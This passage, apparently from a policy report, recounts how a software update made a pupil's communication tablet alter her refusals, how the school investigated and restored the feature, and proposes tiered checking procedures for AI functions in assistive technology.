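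The tablet should not have drafted anything from a message with NO in it. On Wednesday, Nell and her parents agree to a search of her log, and Ruth and the therapist read only the 14 refusals since the weekend. The tablet drafted a sentence for every one and changed the meaning of three. The log also shows a new version number, dated Sunday. Ruth turns off the drafts for the five other pupils who use the app.

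On **Thursday**, the team finds that installing the update on a spare tablet clears the list of excluded words every time. The supplier confirms the fault. The team also realises that it tested whether Nell could reject wrong drafts about her weekend, but never whether she could reject wrong drafts of a refusal.

The following Wednesday, after the supplier has fixed the setting, staff try 60 refusals on the spare tablet, and it speaks all 60 exactly as selected. They also repeat the tests from the retesting plan, and Nell again rejects wrong drafts about her weekend.

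On **Friday**, the team meets. Nell's father wants the drafts removed permanently, but her therapist points out that Nell uses them happily every Monday. When offered pictures of the tablet with and without drafts, Nell picks the one with drafts. The team agrees to restore them for weekend news and to check the exclusions after every update. If the exclusions fail again, the team will remove the drafts permanently. Ruth enters the incident in the register, tells the other families and asks the supplier to warn its other customers.

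The model's accuracy tests alone would not have revealed this fault, because the update had changed a setting. The school found out because an assistant had a paper board and asked Nell what was wrong.

### Do these demands delay access?

In nearly all the districts GAO studied, staff had little or no time even for training on assistive technology. A slow approval process could leave children waiting, or push teachers towards free tools that nobody has checked. Nell, for example, would keep losing her turn in conversations for as long as she went without sentence drafts.

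The procedure therefore never delays the device itself, and the amount of checking depends on the harm an unnoticed mistake could do. Suppose 40 pupils in a district want AI functions, of whom 30 want word prediction, eight want sentence drafts and two want speech without confirmation. If the checks take one, eight and 20 hours per pupil respectively, they total 30 + 64 + 40 = 134 hours a year. Giving everyone the strictest check would take 800 hours. These figures are guesses, but 134 hours is slightly less than one teacher with 20 pupils spends on IEPs.

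Districts can also share the work by having one district test a product's exact speech, exports and offline use for the whole region, so each school only has to test how its own pupils use the product. Four of the eight districts in GAO's study already had assistive technology teams that could organise this. Pupils who read well can often finish before the deadlines, since a teenager who catches every wrong draft in one session does not need 20 days.

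A school that misses the five-day deadline for checking word prediction should turn the tool on and finish the check later. If the check on sentence drafts is late, they should stay off, but the district should tell the family in writing the reason for the delay and when it will decide. The district should also record how long each child waited and what each check found. If a year of checks on word prediction finds no problems, the district can shorten them and spend the time saved on checking sentence drafts.
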